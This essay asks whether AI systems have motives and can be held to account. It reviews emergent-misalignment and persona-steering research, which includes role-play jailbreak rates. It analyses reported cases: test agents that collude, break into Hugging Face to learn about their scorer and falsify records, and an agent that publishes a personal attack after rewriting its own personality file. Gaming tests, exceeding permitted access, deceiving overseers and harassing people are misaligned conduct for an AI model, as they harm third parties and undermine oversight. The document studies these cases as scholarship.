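Suppose a model tells a user that his plan to open a snail restaurant is brilliant. It may have a lasting tendency to flatter people, or it may only be echoing the enthusiasm in his message. Four kinds of evidence would support the first explanation:

- The model also flatters people who ask about their poems or tax returns, however they word their questions.
- Somebody who knows about the tendency can predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried yet.
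- Researchers can measure something inside the model that produces the flattery, and altering it makes the flattery stronger or weaker.
- The model goes on flattering people when its input suggests that nobody is checking its answers.

Showing that a tendency is lasting, predictable, internally caused and present whether or not anyone is watching would not prove that it is a motive. A printer that jams in damp weather has a tendency with all four features. A motive also has to combine with beliefs. If a model flatters a user because it aims to please him, it should stop when he mentions that he can't stand flattery. Most research so far is about whether models' tendencies last, with much less on whether they work as aims.

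### The character that developers want

Companies that build language models often publish a document, called a constitution or a model specification, that describes how a model should behave and what it should value. They also use such documents in training. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle from the document, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and training rewards the sort of answer it picks. The developers hope that the finished model will behave as the document describes without having the document in its input, so that its good conduct comes from trained dispositions rather than an instruction.

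A constitution shows only what character the developer wanted. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed the values that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Claude mostly expressed values to do with competent and supportive help, together with a strong sense of ethics, which is roughly what a developer would hope for. But the values it expressed depended heavily on the ones its users expressed. Claude may have been adapting tactfully to its users, or it may have no values of its own, and it is hard to tell which from conversations alone.

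### The same tendency across tasks

The easiest way to study a model's character is to give it a personality questionnaire. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that questionnaires can measure a model's traits reliably under some conditions, and that the results are somewhat related to its later behaviour. That relationship may be weak. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), training a model to follow instructions, or telling it to adopt a persona, makes its self-descriptions more stable but does not reliably make its behaviour match them.

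Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked at what agents do instead. They collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and tasks such as software engineering and research. For each record they measured 318 features, such as how often the agent planned, what it tended to do next and what kinds of words it used. They adjusted the results for the task and for the software surrounding the model, then kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

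- **Stability:** they split each model's runs on a task into two random halves, and the averages for the two halves had to agree closely (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7).
- **Consistency:** models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- **Discriminability:** differences between models had to account for at least 10 per cent of the remaining variation.

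Zhao and colleagues grouped the seventy-nine features that passed into six broad traits. Two describe what agents do (planful and deliberate), and four describe the language they use (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). These traits were almost unrelated to the models' self-reports on questionnaires, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11.

This is good evidence that some tendencies belong to the model rather than the task. But the tests are lenient, since a feature could pass even if 90 per cent of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model. The traits are also mostly matters of style. "Responsible" describes an agent's choice of words, so a high score doesn't mean that it behaves responsibly, and a "planful" agent could be planning a crime. Hume counted prudence and wit among the virtues, so he might still have admired a planful agent. It would be more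 useful for judging blame to know whether models have lasting tendencies to deceive or hurt people.

### Causes inside the model

Some evidence of such tendencies comes from an unintended effect of training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were answers to programming requests that contained code with security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

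Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The copies trained on correct advice showed no such change. Training on one kind of bad conduct had therefore produced a tendency that appeared in many other situations.

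Wang and colleagues then looked for its cause. While a model works out an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They used a second program to break GPT-4o's activations down into about 2.1 million features, each a pattern that tends to appear with a certain sort of text. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training and tested each by steering, which means adding the pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features had the most control over malicious answers, and the strongest was one they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. The feature's activity could sometimes be used to detect that training was making a model malicious before this showed in the model's answers.

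Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature made a well-behaved model give malicious answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their normal rate of such answers. The researchers searched a million web pages for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. The models seem to have learned these characters from human writing long before training on bad advice brought them out.

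Other results are mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona pattern from a model's activations throughout a limited kind of fine-tuning. The rate of malicious answers fell from 4.75 per cent to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random pattern of the same size lowered it only to 4.4 per cent. But when they steered a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning, the rate rose from about 24 per cent to about 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training overcompensating for the steering. The paper also describes work by Rao and colleagues, who argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment and for its repair is less robust than researchers had claimed.

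Researchers have also looked for patterns that correspond to ordinary traits. Chen and colleagues (2025) found them for traits like the habit of flattering users, and call them persona vectors. Such patterns may be better for detecting a trait than for changing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites this finding for the Big Five, the broad traits such as extraversion that psychologists measure most often.

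A trait can be settled even if some interventions would remove it. A man may be patient all his life although a brain injury would make him irritable, and Sally's kindness was settled until the psychologists replaced it. So the misalignment that Wang and colleagues produced with insecure code may have been settled, even though about 200 examples of good conduct were enough to remove it. A model's weights, and the tendencies they produce, stay the same unless someone retrains it. A more serious doubt is that these tendencies may depend so much on the input that a model has a different character in every conversation.

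### Roles and long conversations

Developers train most models to play a helpful and harmless character called the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three models stick to it. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles and recorded its average activations in each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant, with consultants and analysts at the Assistant's end and bards and hermits near the other. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the Assistant. Steering the models toward the Assistant made them less harmful, and steering them away made them more likely to claim to be somebody else. One model normally gave its own name when playing a debugger, but when steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer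 with over ten years' experience.

So the Assistant has a cause inside the model that researchers can measure and alter. But prompts can easily displace it. When asked directly for something harmful, the models gave a harmful answer between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. When the request came with instructions to play a character who would comply, such as a violent extremist, the rate rose to between 65 and 89 per cent.

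The models also drifted away from the Assistant when nobody was trying to dislodge it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away when users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its nature. In one conversation, a model drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

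They also found a way to tighten the tether. At several stages of the calculation, they replaced the activations *h* by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along it the model is, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If the model is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 2 units below, the rule adds 2 units of *v* and brings it back to τ (taking *v* to have a length of 1). This cut harmful answers to the role-playing requests by nearly 60 per cent and did not lower the models' scores on tests of ability.

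The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have more stable characters. But software that turns a model into an agent can make its character less stable. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured how the personalities of AI systems change with location. They were stable in neutral conditions but shifted when the location changed. The shifts were largest in agents built with the AutoGen toolkit, whose conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. Comparable changes in humans are usually below 0.8.

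### Whether people are any steadier

People's conduct also depends on their surroundings. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most volunteers kept giving a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that a person's behavior in one situation poorly predicts their behavior in another, with correlations seldom above 0.3. Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris have since doubted whether people have character traits of the traditional kind at all. Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that traits show up well enough when researchers average behavior over many occasions.

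Zhao and colleagues adapted their consistency test from this debate. Their threshold of 0.3 is about the figure Mischel thought too low, and they applied it to averages over many runs, which makes the threshold easier to reach. By this standard, the evidence that models have traits is no stronger than the evidence that people do, and it covers fewer of the traits that matter for blame.

Still, inconsistent behavior alone can't show that models have no character, or it would show the same about Milgram's volunteers. A bigger difference between people and models is that people remember how they acted in other settings. A woman who is harsh at work and gentle at home may be ashamed in the evening of what she said in the morning. A model can play a demon in one conversation and the Assistant in thousands of others at the same moment, and usually no information passes between those conversations.

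### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

None of this research shows that a model's tendencies work as aims. An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why they did this. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents did and what they wrote to themselves while working.

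Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and they looked for a way to cheat. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. To examine this, an AI program read the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it detected.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
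|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

When the program had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or records to about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

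The best reason to attribute a motive to the agents is that they acted on a mistaken belief. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their conduct is hard to explain without mentioning what they believed and what they were trying to achieve. It is therefore unlike a printer jamming, and it comes close to meeting List's test for intentional agency.

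The agents also wrote about reasons against the attack, and many noted that it was outside their task. One observed that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking too, and concluded, "We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. A third wanted to email a stranger for access to some data but asked the others first. It gave up the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulative, although the agents were already using a computer they had broken into. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A gang of human thieves could plausibly show the same mixture of scruples, loyalty and wrongdoing.

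### What the records can show

In Porter's experiments it was unclear whether the reasons a model gave had anything to do with its decision. The same doubt applies here, but less strongly, because the agents wrote their reasoning before and during the attack, not afterwards in answer to a question, and their actions fit it. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. But the agents seemed to think that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little motive to write it for show.

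An experiment that changed the supposed motive would provide better evidence. For example, researchers could give similar agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, most of these agents should not attack it. METR could not try this on the model that most of the original agents used, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. METR also had to rely on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records. About 5 per cent of the attackers had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it often adopted the agents' point of view, which may have made their motives look better than they were.

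The records also complicate the idea that a settled tendency should persist when nobody is watching. The agents tried to make their conduct look legitimate to the scorer, and acted differently where they thought it would not check. This counts against a settled tendency to follow the rules of the test, but supports a settled aim of getting a good score, which explains both what they tried to show and what they tried to hide. Similarly, a man who slows down only for speed cameras may have a settled wish to avoid fines, even though he has no settled respect for the speed limit. If a model behaves well only when it seems to be under test, researchers should look for an aim that explains both kinds of conduct before concluding that it has no stable character.

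The finding about the scorer concerns what moved the agents that week, not how long their aims would have lasted. METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular rounds of training had reinforced what they did. Both questions concern whether the agents' motives were settled.

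### What has the motive

If the attack had a motive, it might have belonged to the weights, to the persona that training gave the model, or to the individual run (one agent working on one task from start to finish).

The weights last longest. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, which helps to explain why so many of them behaved alike. But weights do nothing until someone runs them, and Lu and colleagues produced hundreds of different characters from one set.

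When users call a model kind or smug, they mean its persona, which is more specific than the weights and lasts longer than a run. However, companies keep a model's name when they replace the weights, and the persona may change with them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 traits, mostly habits of style, in successive models from three families. Averaged across the traits, the largest difference between any two models in a family was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for the models of Google and Anthropic. For using bold and italic text, one ChatGPT model scored −0.42 and another 0.34. Someone who resents ChatGPT for a habit it had last year may therefore resent a persona that no longer exists.

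The run is what acts, and it has the information, the plan and whatever beliefs lead to the action. In the attack on Hugging Face, runs gave themselves names, made promises to one another and objected to each other's plans. One run near the end of its budget passed its notes to a newer run with the same task. But a run lasts days at most and may leave behind only its notes.

The motive seems to belong to the run, while the weights and the persona explain why runs tend to have motives of that kind. Similarly, a man may be angry at his neighbour today, and his bad temper explains why he is so often angry. But his anger and his temper both belong to him, whereas thousands of runs can share a bad temper even if only a few of them ever get angry.

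This affects what people could reasonably feel. Suppose that a week after the attack, a woman uses one of the models involved to plan a holiday. The run that answers her took no part in the break-in, so resenting it would be like resenting a burglar's identical twin. She could still think badly of the model, because the same weights might lead this run to do something similar. Disapproval of a character can apply to every run that shares it, but resentment for an injury seems appropriate only toward the run that caused it.

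### One run or many

Hume's readers disagree about how long a motive must last before it can justify blame. Neither Hume nor these readers were writing about language models, so applying their views to trained dispositions requires inference.

If blame requires a character trait, a single run is never enough evidence, and an observer needs many runs in different situations. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. But these agents had similar tasks, read the same messages and urged each other on, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 533 independent ones. Evidence that agents on the same weights also broke rules when working alone on something like a tax return would be more informative. There is a little evidence from other situations, since several researchers told METR that the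 models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

On Chamberlain's reading, blame needs only a short chain of connected mental states, so one run may be enough to justify it. In one run, an agent read that others had found a way into Hugging Face, expected to learn about the scorer there, noted that this was outside its task, went in, and reported what it found. If its written reasoning reflects the states that moved it to act, an observer can connect the attack with those states without knowing about other runs.

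The two readings also differ on drift. When a model has drifted from the Assistant persona during a long conversation and encourages a user's thoughts of suicide, on the trait reading this is out of character and so poor evidence of what the model is like. The exception is a model that drifts in the same way with most distressed users, because its readiness to drift is then itself a trait. On Chamberlain's reading, whatever moved the model at the time is what counts, even if the conduct was out of character.

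They also disagree about good conduct. If a short chain is enough, people can approve at once of the agent that refused to take part. If a trait is required, they have to ask whether other runs would have refused in its place, and most of those in a similar position did not. Its refusal may even have depended on a few random draws among likely words. If a soldier refused to join a massacre, people would not ordinarily withhold credit because his comrades, or his twin brother, had joined it. But they would assume that he had a character of his own, whereas this run shared its weights with hundreds that took part.

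On the reading that seemed to fit Hume's words best, a passing motive is enough for some blame and a settled one brings more. This reading also gives the most sensible results here. An observer could disapprove somewhat of each run that joined the attack knowing that it was wrong, and approve of the one that refused. Before disapproving of the model as a whole, she would need to see the same disregard for other people's property in different kinds of work. Both judgments assume that the states that moved the agents count as motives, which Hume would probably have denied unless the agents were conscious.

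## Holding an AI system to account in practice

When an AI agent causes harm, people have to decide how to respond, usually long before anyone knows whether it had a motive. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. Shambaugh investigated the attack in public, and the person who ran the agent later described how he had set it up.

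### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The dispute began over a minor change that might have made Matplotlib faster. The agent submitted the code and Shambaugh rejected it (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project required a human to take part in any new contribution, and that he had set this task aside as practice for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words. According to Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026), the post called him a hypocrite and claimed that he had felt threatened by an AI that could do such work. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. It later published an apology but left the original post online.

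The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He had used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work through its own accounts with little supervision, and had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it. He switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent told him about a comment on its work, he usually told it to respond without asking him. He said that he had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported the complaints, he told it only to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

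A file called SOUL.md described the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and said that everything else was fair game. It did not mention attacking people. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when the lines about backing down and free speech were added.

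Nobody can check most of this, because the operator is anonymous and has published no full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period.

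### Answering for an action or being managed

One test of whether a response treats an agent as answerable is whether the response depends on the agent understanding what it did wrong. A reproach does, but a locked door works equally well on a burglar and on a bear, which has no such understanding. Locking the door is part of what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which people manage someone instead of blaming him.

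In the remark about professionalism, the operator criticized the agent but gave no reason, so the agent had little to understand. Telling the agent that it had invented Shambaugh's motives would have treated it as more answerable, provided that someone then checked whether it also stopped inventing motives for other people. An OpenClaw agent starts each session with only its files as a record of earlier ones, so even good criticism is lost if nobody writes it into a file.

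People can also demand an explanation, which treats the agent as answerable if they expect it to defend or take back what it did. But a model can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision, so investigators also need records, which they can examine without treating the system as answerable.

An operator can restrict an agent to manage it, without holding it responsible. In this case, he could have prevented the agent from publishing anything he hadn't read. People also restrict one another, but a court that bans a man from driving tells him why and expects him to see that the ban is just. Likewise, an operator who gives an agent wider permissions after a year of good conduct may simply have found it reliable.

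Withdrawing an agent controls it completely by ending its activity. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and server that MJ Rathbun ran on. The deletion stopped the agent but may also have destroyed the history of its personality file, which could have shown who wrote the crucial lines. Shambaugh had asked GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, to keep the account as a public record.

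Punishment is the hardest response to apply to a machine, because it must impose a loss on the offender, and nobody knows what would count as a loss for MJ Rathbun. If a court fined the agent, its operator would have to pay. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, says that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. This seems right about sanctions but too strong about repair. MJ Rathbun could have taken the post down and corrected its errors, whether or not it felt anything, and Shambaugh could reasonably have wanted that more than an apology.

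### Reform, treatment or replacement

Developers often respond to a model's bad conduct by retraining it, which could be compared to reforming, treating or replacing a person. A person reforms when she changes because she sees what was wrong with her conduct. Treatment changes her without relying on her understanding, as a drug might calm a violent temper, and replacement puts someone else in her place.

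Most retraining looks like treatment. It adjusts the weights to make some answers more likely, and does not require the model to agree. When Wang and colleagues retrained their malicious models on examples of good conduct, the method did not require the models to understand why malice is wrong. Constitutional AI is a little closer to reform, because the model criticises its own answers, but the developers still choose the principles and carry out the training.

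Good conduct in new situations is not enough to show that a model has reformed. Training on bad car advice made models malicious about other subjects too, but nobody would say the models had discovered a reason for malice. Researchers would also need to show that the model's assessment of its earlier conduct caused the improvement, for example by altering that assessment and checking whether the improvement disappeared.

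A company that trains a new model from scratch and gives it the old name has replaced the offender. Smaller changes are harder to classify because it is unclear what counts as the offender. If it is the set of weights, retraining may alter only a few habits, which suggests treatment rather than replacement. But if it is the run that did the harm, that run has usually ended, and later training can't improve it. A retrained model also deserves little credit for the change, for the same reason that people hesitate to praise Chuck after psychologists have given him kinder values.

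An agent that edits its own personality file might come closer to reform than a model whose developers alter its weights. Suppose MJ Rathbun had written in its file that it must not guess at people's motives, because it had hurt someone that way, and had then followed this rule in later disputes. Its own account of the wrong would have helped to change its conduct. But self-editing might also have caused the attack. Shambaugh thinks the agent may have made itself more combative this way.

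### Whether MJ Rathbun was to blame

It is not obvious what we would hold to account. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network log in which an intruder identifies itself as a version of Claude. The name alone does not show whether the intrusion came from the company that makes Claude, one of its customers or somebody else. Similarly, "MJ Rathbun" was the name of an account and a set of files that worked with several models, and nobody has established which model wrote the attack. The best candidate is the run that wrote the attack, with the personality file in its input.

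Hume's account requires that the attack reveal a motive and, on the usual reading, a settled one. In this run, the agent did seem to have an aim. It wrote about the person who had refused its code, accused him of bias, and put a link where he and his colleagues would see it. But it may have been imitating the many angry posts programmers have written about rejected code, and there is no record of its reasoning to help decide between these explanations.

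The evidence for a settled motive is weaker. The instruction not to back down would have affected every run that read it, but this was the agent's only known attack, and it apologised within the same 59 hours. It would not matter to Hume that the combativeness came from a file, because he did not ask where a character came from. But he did require a fit object of hatred to be conscious, and nothing in the case shows that the agent was conscious. The facts therefore support, at most, mild disapproval of a passing motive, and only from a Humean who drops the consciousness requirement.

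Strawson's account requires that the attack show ill will or indifference toward Shambaugh, and that the agent be able to recognise a demand for regard. The post looks like ill will, because in it the agent tried to shame a volunteer by inventing discreditable motives for him. The apology may suggest that the agent recognised the demand, but for Strawson an apology has to renounce the attitude behind the injury, and this one left the injury in place. The facts do not show that the agent could do more than write what people write when others complain. Shambaugh mostly took the objective attitude. He writes that there is no "feedback mechanism" to correct such an agent, and he asked its operator to shut it down.

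Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether the process that produced the attack could recognise a sensible pattern of reasons, including moral ones, and react to at least one. To apply it, researchers would restore the agent's files and change the facts it is given. They might tell it that its code contained a serious error, or that Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners, and see whether it still attacked him. The apology suggests it could react to something. But nobody has run this experiment, and no outsider could run it properly without knowing which model to use.

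They also require that the agent have made the process its own by taking responsibility for it. When people said the agent's operator was responsible, it replied that employers can correct or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas it could "only operate within the parameters I was given". Shambaugh found the comment confused, and it may not express a settled view. If we take it at face value, the agent is refusing responsibility and so fails this requirement. Eshleman's objection applies here too, since it would be odd if an agent could escape blame by denying that anyone may blame it. But even without the ownership requirement, no one has shown that the agent responds to moral reasons.

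The operator is easier to judge on the same accounts. He could understand that an agent with strong opinions and its own blog might harm someone, and he could have read what it published. Telling it not to ask him showed some indifference to the people it dealt with. Leaving it running after the attack is harder to excuse, because by then he no longer had to foresee the harm. If he ordered the attack, he is plainly to blame for that as well.

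### Blaming the machine to excuse people

The bioethicist writing in Truthdig fears that legal personhood for AI would allow what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which people say that the agent did it and they did not. The argument applies to moral blame as well:

1. When a machine causes harm, the people behind it have an interest in blaming someone else.
2. The machine is a convenient choice, because it does not defend itself and loses nothing.
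3. If others accept this, the people behind it escape blame and have less reason to take care.
4. So others should not blame machines.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position in September 2026. Asked at a conference in Austin about an OpenAI agent that had reportedly hacked an Australian government website, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes him as saying that the man who wielded the hammer should suffer the consequences. He also claimed that, in many cases where companies said their agents had broken loose, audit trails would show that people had told the agents to do what they did.

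That may be true of some incidents, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face badly, since METR found that many of the agents had noted that the attack was outside their task. The hammer is also a poor comparison for MJ Rathbun, because a man with a hammer chooses what to hit, and Rathbun's operator apparently did not choose Shambaugh. But Ferguson's practical conclusion does not depend on agents being like hammers, since a man who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for the bite even though the dog chose whom to bite.

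The laundering argument is about the effects of blaming machines, so it cannot show that they are never to blame. A common reply to it is that responsibility can be shared without being reduced. If two men rob a shop together, neither is less guilty because the other took part. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies, and people can blame a company for a fraud without blaming the directors who arranged it any less. Similarly, if MJ Rathbun were partly to blame, its operator would still be responsible for telling it not to ask him.

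Compensation differs from blame because a victim's losses come to a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays, the others don't have to. The mock jurors whom Nguyen and colleagues studied also had to divide a fixed total of fault, and people may divide blame this way even when they are only deciding whom to be angry with.

The comparison with robbers also leaves out supervision. Parents answer for less of what their children do as the children learn to answer for themselves. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that people might treat an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. If that happened, the operator's duty to supervise the agent might shrink. For now, the danger is that operators will claim this reduced duty before their agents can take over any of the responsibility. The reply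 therefore shows that blaming a machine need not excuse people, but there is still good reason to watch for operators who use it as an excuse.

### Attributing an agent's conduct to people

Lawyers have proposed several ways to assign liability without deciding whether a machine is to blame. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind the system. They point out that the law already holds people to contracts they privately meant as jokes, and convicts companies, which have no minds, based on what their employees knew.

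They would have courts consider five things:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursued a goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable its users were

To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a piece of server software while they introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. This is modest evidence about motives, because the agent was only keeping to a goal that someone had given it. It may be enough for distinguishing purposeful conduct from accidents, which is their aim. They say explicitly that purposeful conduct alone does not make such a system a candidate for blame.

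On this approach, the gap between what MJ Rathbun's operator asked for and what the agent did would count in favour of treating the attack as intentional conduct, which a court could then attribute to the operator. The gap would not excuse him. Developers, deployers and users would each answer for what they controlled. The proposal needs a theory of when behaviour is purposeful, without needing one of the system's own responsibility.

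Recent law mostly takes the same approach. Mondaq reports that AB 316, a California statute signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a Florida federal court let several claims go ahead without deciding who was at fault or whether the system was conscious or a legal person.

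These rules help only if the victim can find a defendant. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) says that accountability needs one reliable link from an action to an agent and another from the agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. In Shambaugh's case, everyone could see which account had published the attack, but the second link was missing because the operator never gave his name.

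### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, have devised a model based on medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the model sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
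|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | **Pomeranian:** a city's chatbot that gives business owners bad legal advice | **Fox:** an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified |
| Higher risk | **Pit bull:** a system that helps decide which emergency patients doctors see first | **Wolf:** a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls would be liable for the harm those agents did, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate foxes, though the creator of a malicious model might still be liable. Regulators would keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner and permissions, which would have given Shambaugh the link to an owner that he lacked.

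An agent's category depends on what people can prove about it as well as on what it is like. MJ Rathbun always had an owner, but while nobody could identify the owner, the agent was in effect a fox, and perhaps a wolf. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were more like pit bulls that got loose, because OpenAI was running them, although Harvard Magazine gives the attack as a version of the wolf scenario.

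A dog's owner can be held liable without any theory of the dog's guilt, and the same is true of an AI system's owner. Gervais and Nay accept the comparison but add that, unlike animals, AI systems have designers whose choices courts can examine. For AI systems that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests making the system itself legally liable, as a company can be, with an insurance pool or compensation fund to pay victims. This would not mean that the system is to blame, because its liability would mainly be a way to get victims paid.

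### When nobody is liable

Even good tracing may leave no one liable for some harms. In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, warned of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. Huq describes two of the Commission's examples in a survey of ideas about AI and criminal liability. A robot might injure a child although its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, or an AI system might make false statements to investors without any employee's knowledge.

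The Law Commission observed that gaps in liability also exist outside AI, because the law has never made someone liable for every harm. A gap is a reason for reform only if it defeats the purposes of liability.

One possible reform would give AI systems legal personality, so that others could sue or prosecute them. The paper proposed no changes to the law, and Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes its view that current systems may not be advanced enough for legal personality. Legal Futures reports that the Commission said there would have to be a way to sanction a system that committed a crime. Civil claims against a system would require money or insurance behind it, but no theory of its guilt. The Commission also worried that legal personality might shield developers, which is a legal version of the laundering argument.

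### Deterring a machine that nobody can blame

In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose deterring AI systems without blaming them. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. No human had the guilty state of mind that the crime requires, and the agent cannot be guilty either. But if the agent counts penalties as costs, a large enough penalty should deter it.

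Suppose the agent expects to make £1 million by manipulation and puts its chance of getting caught at one in four. A fine of £2 million has an expected cost of only £500,000, so manipulation is still profitable. If the agent keeps its profit when caught, the fine must exceed £4 million to make obeying the law the better choice.

The agent might respond by looking for a way to avoid detection or another crime with a smaller penalty. This is a serious weakness, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of what they had done. Huq reports that Nerantzi and Sartor also describe a design that rules out illegal options before comparing the rest, and a mixed design that forbids the worst crimes and attaches a very large penalty to lesser ones. Each design depends on someone translating the law into terms the system can apply.

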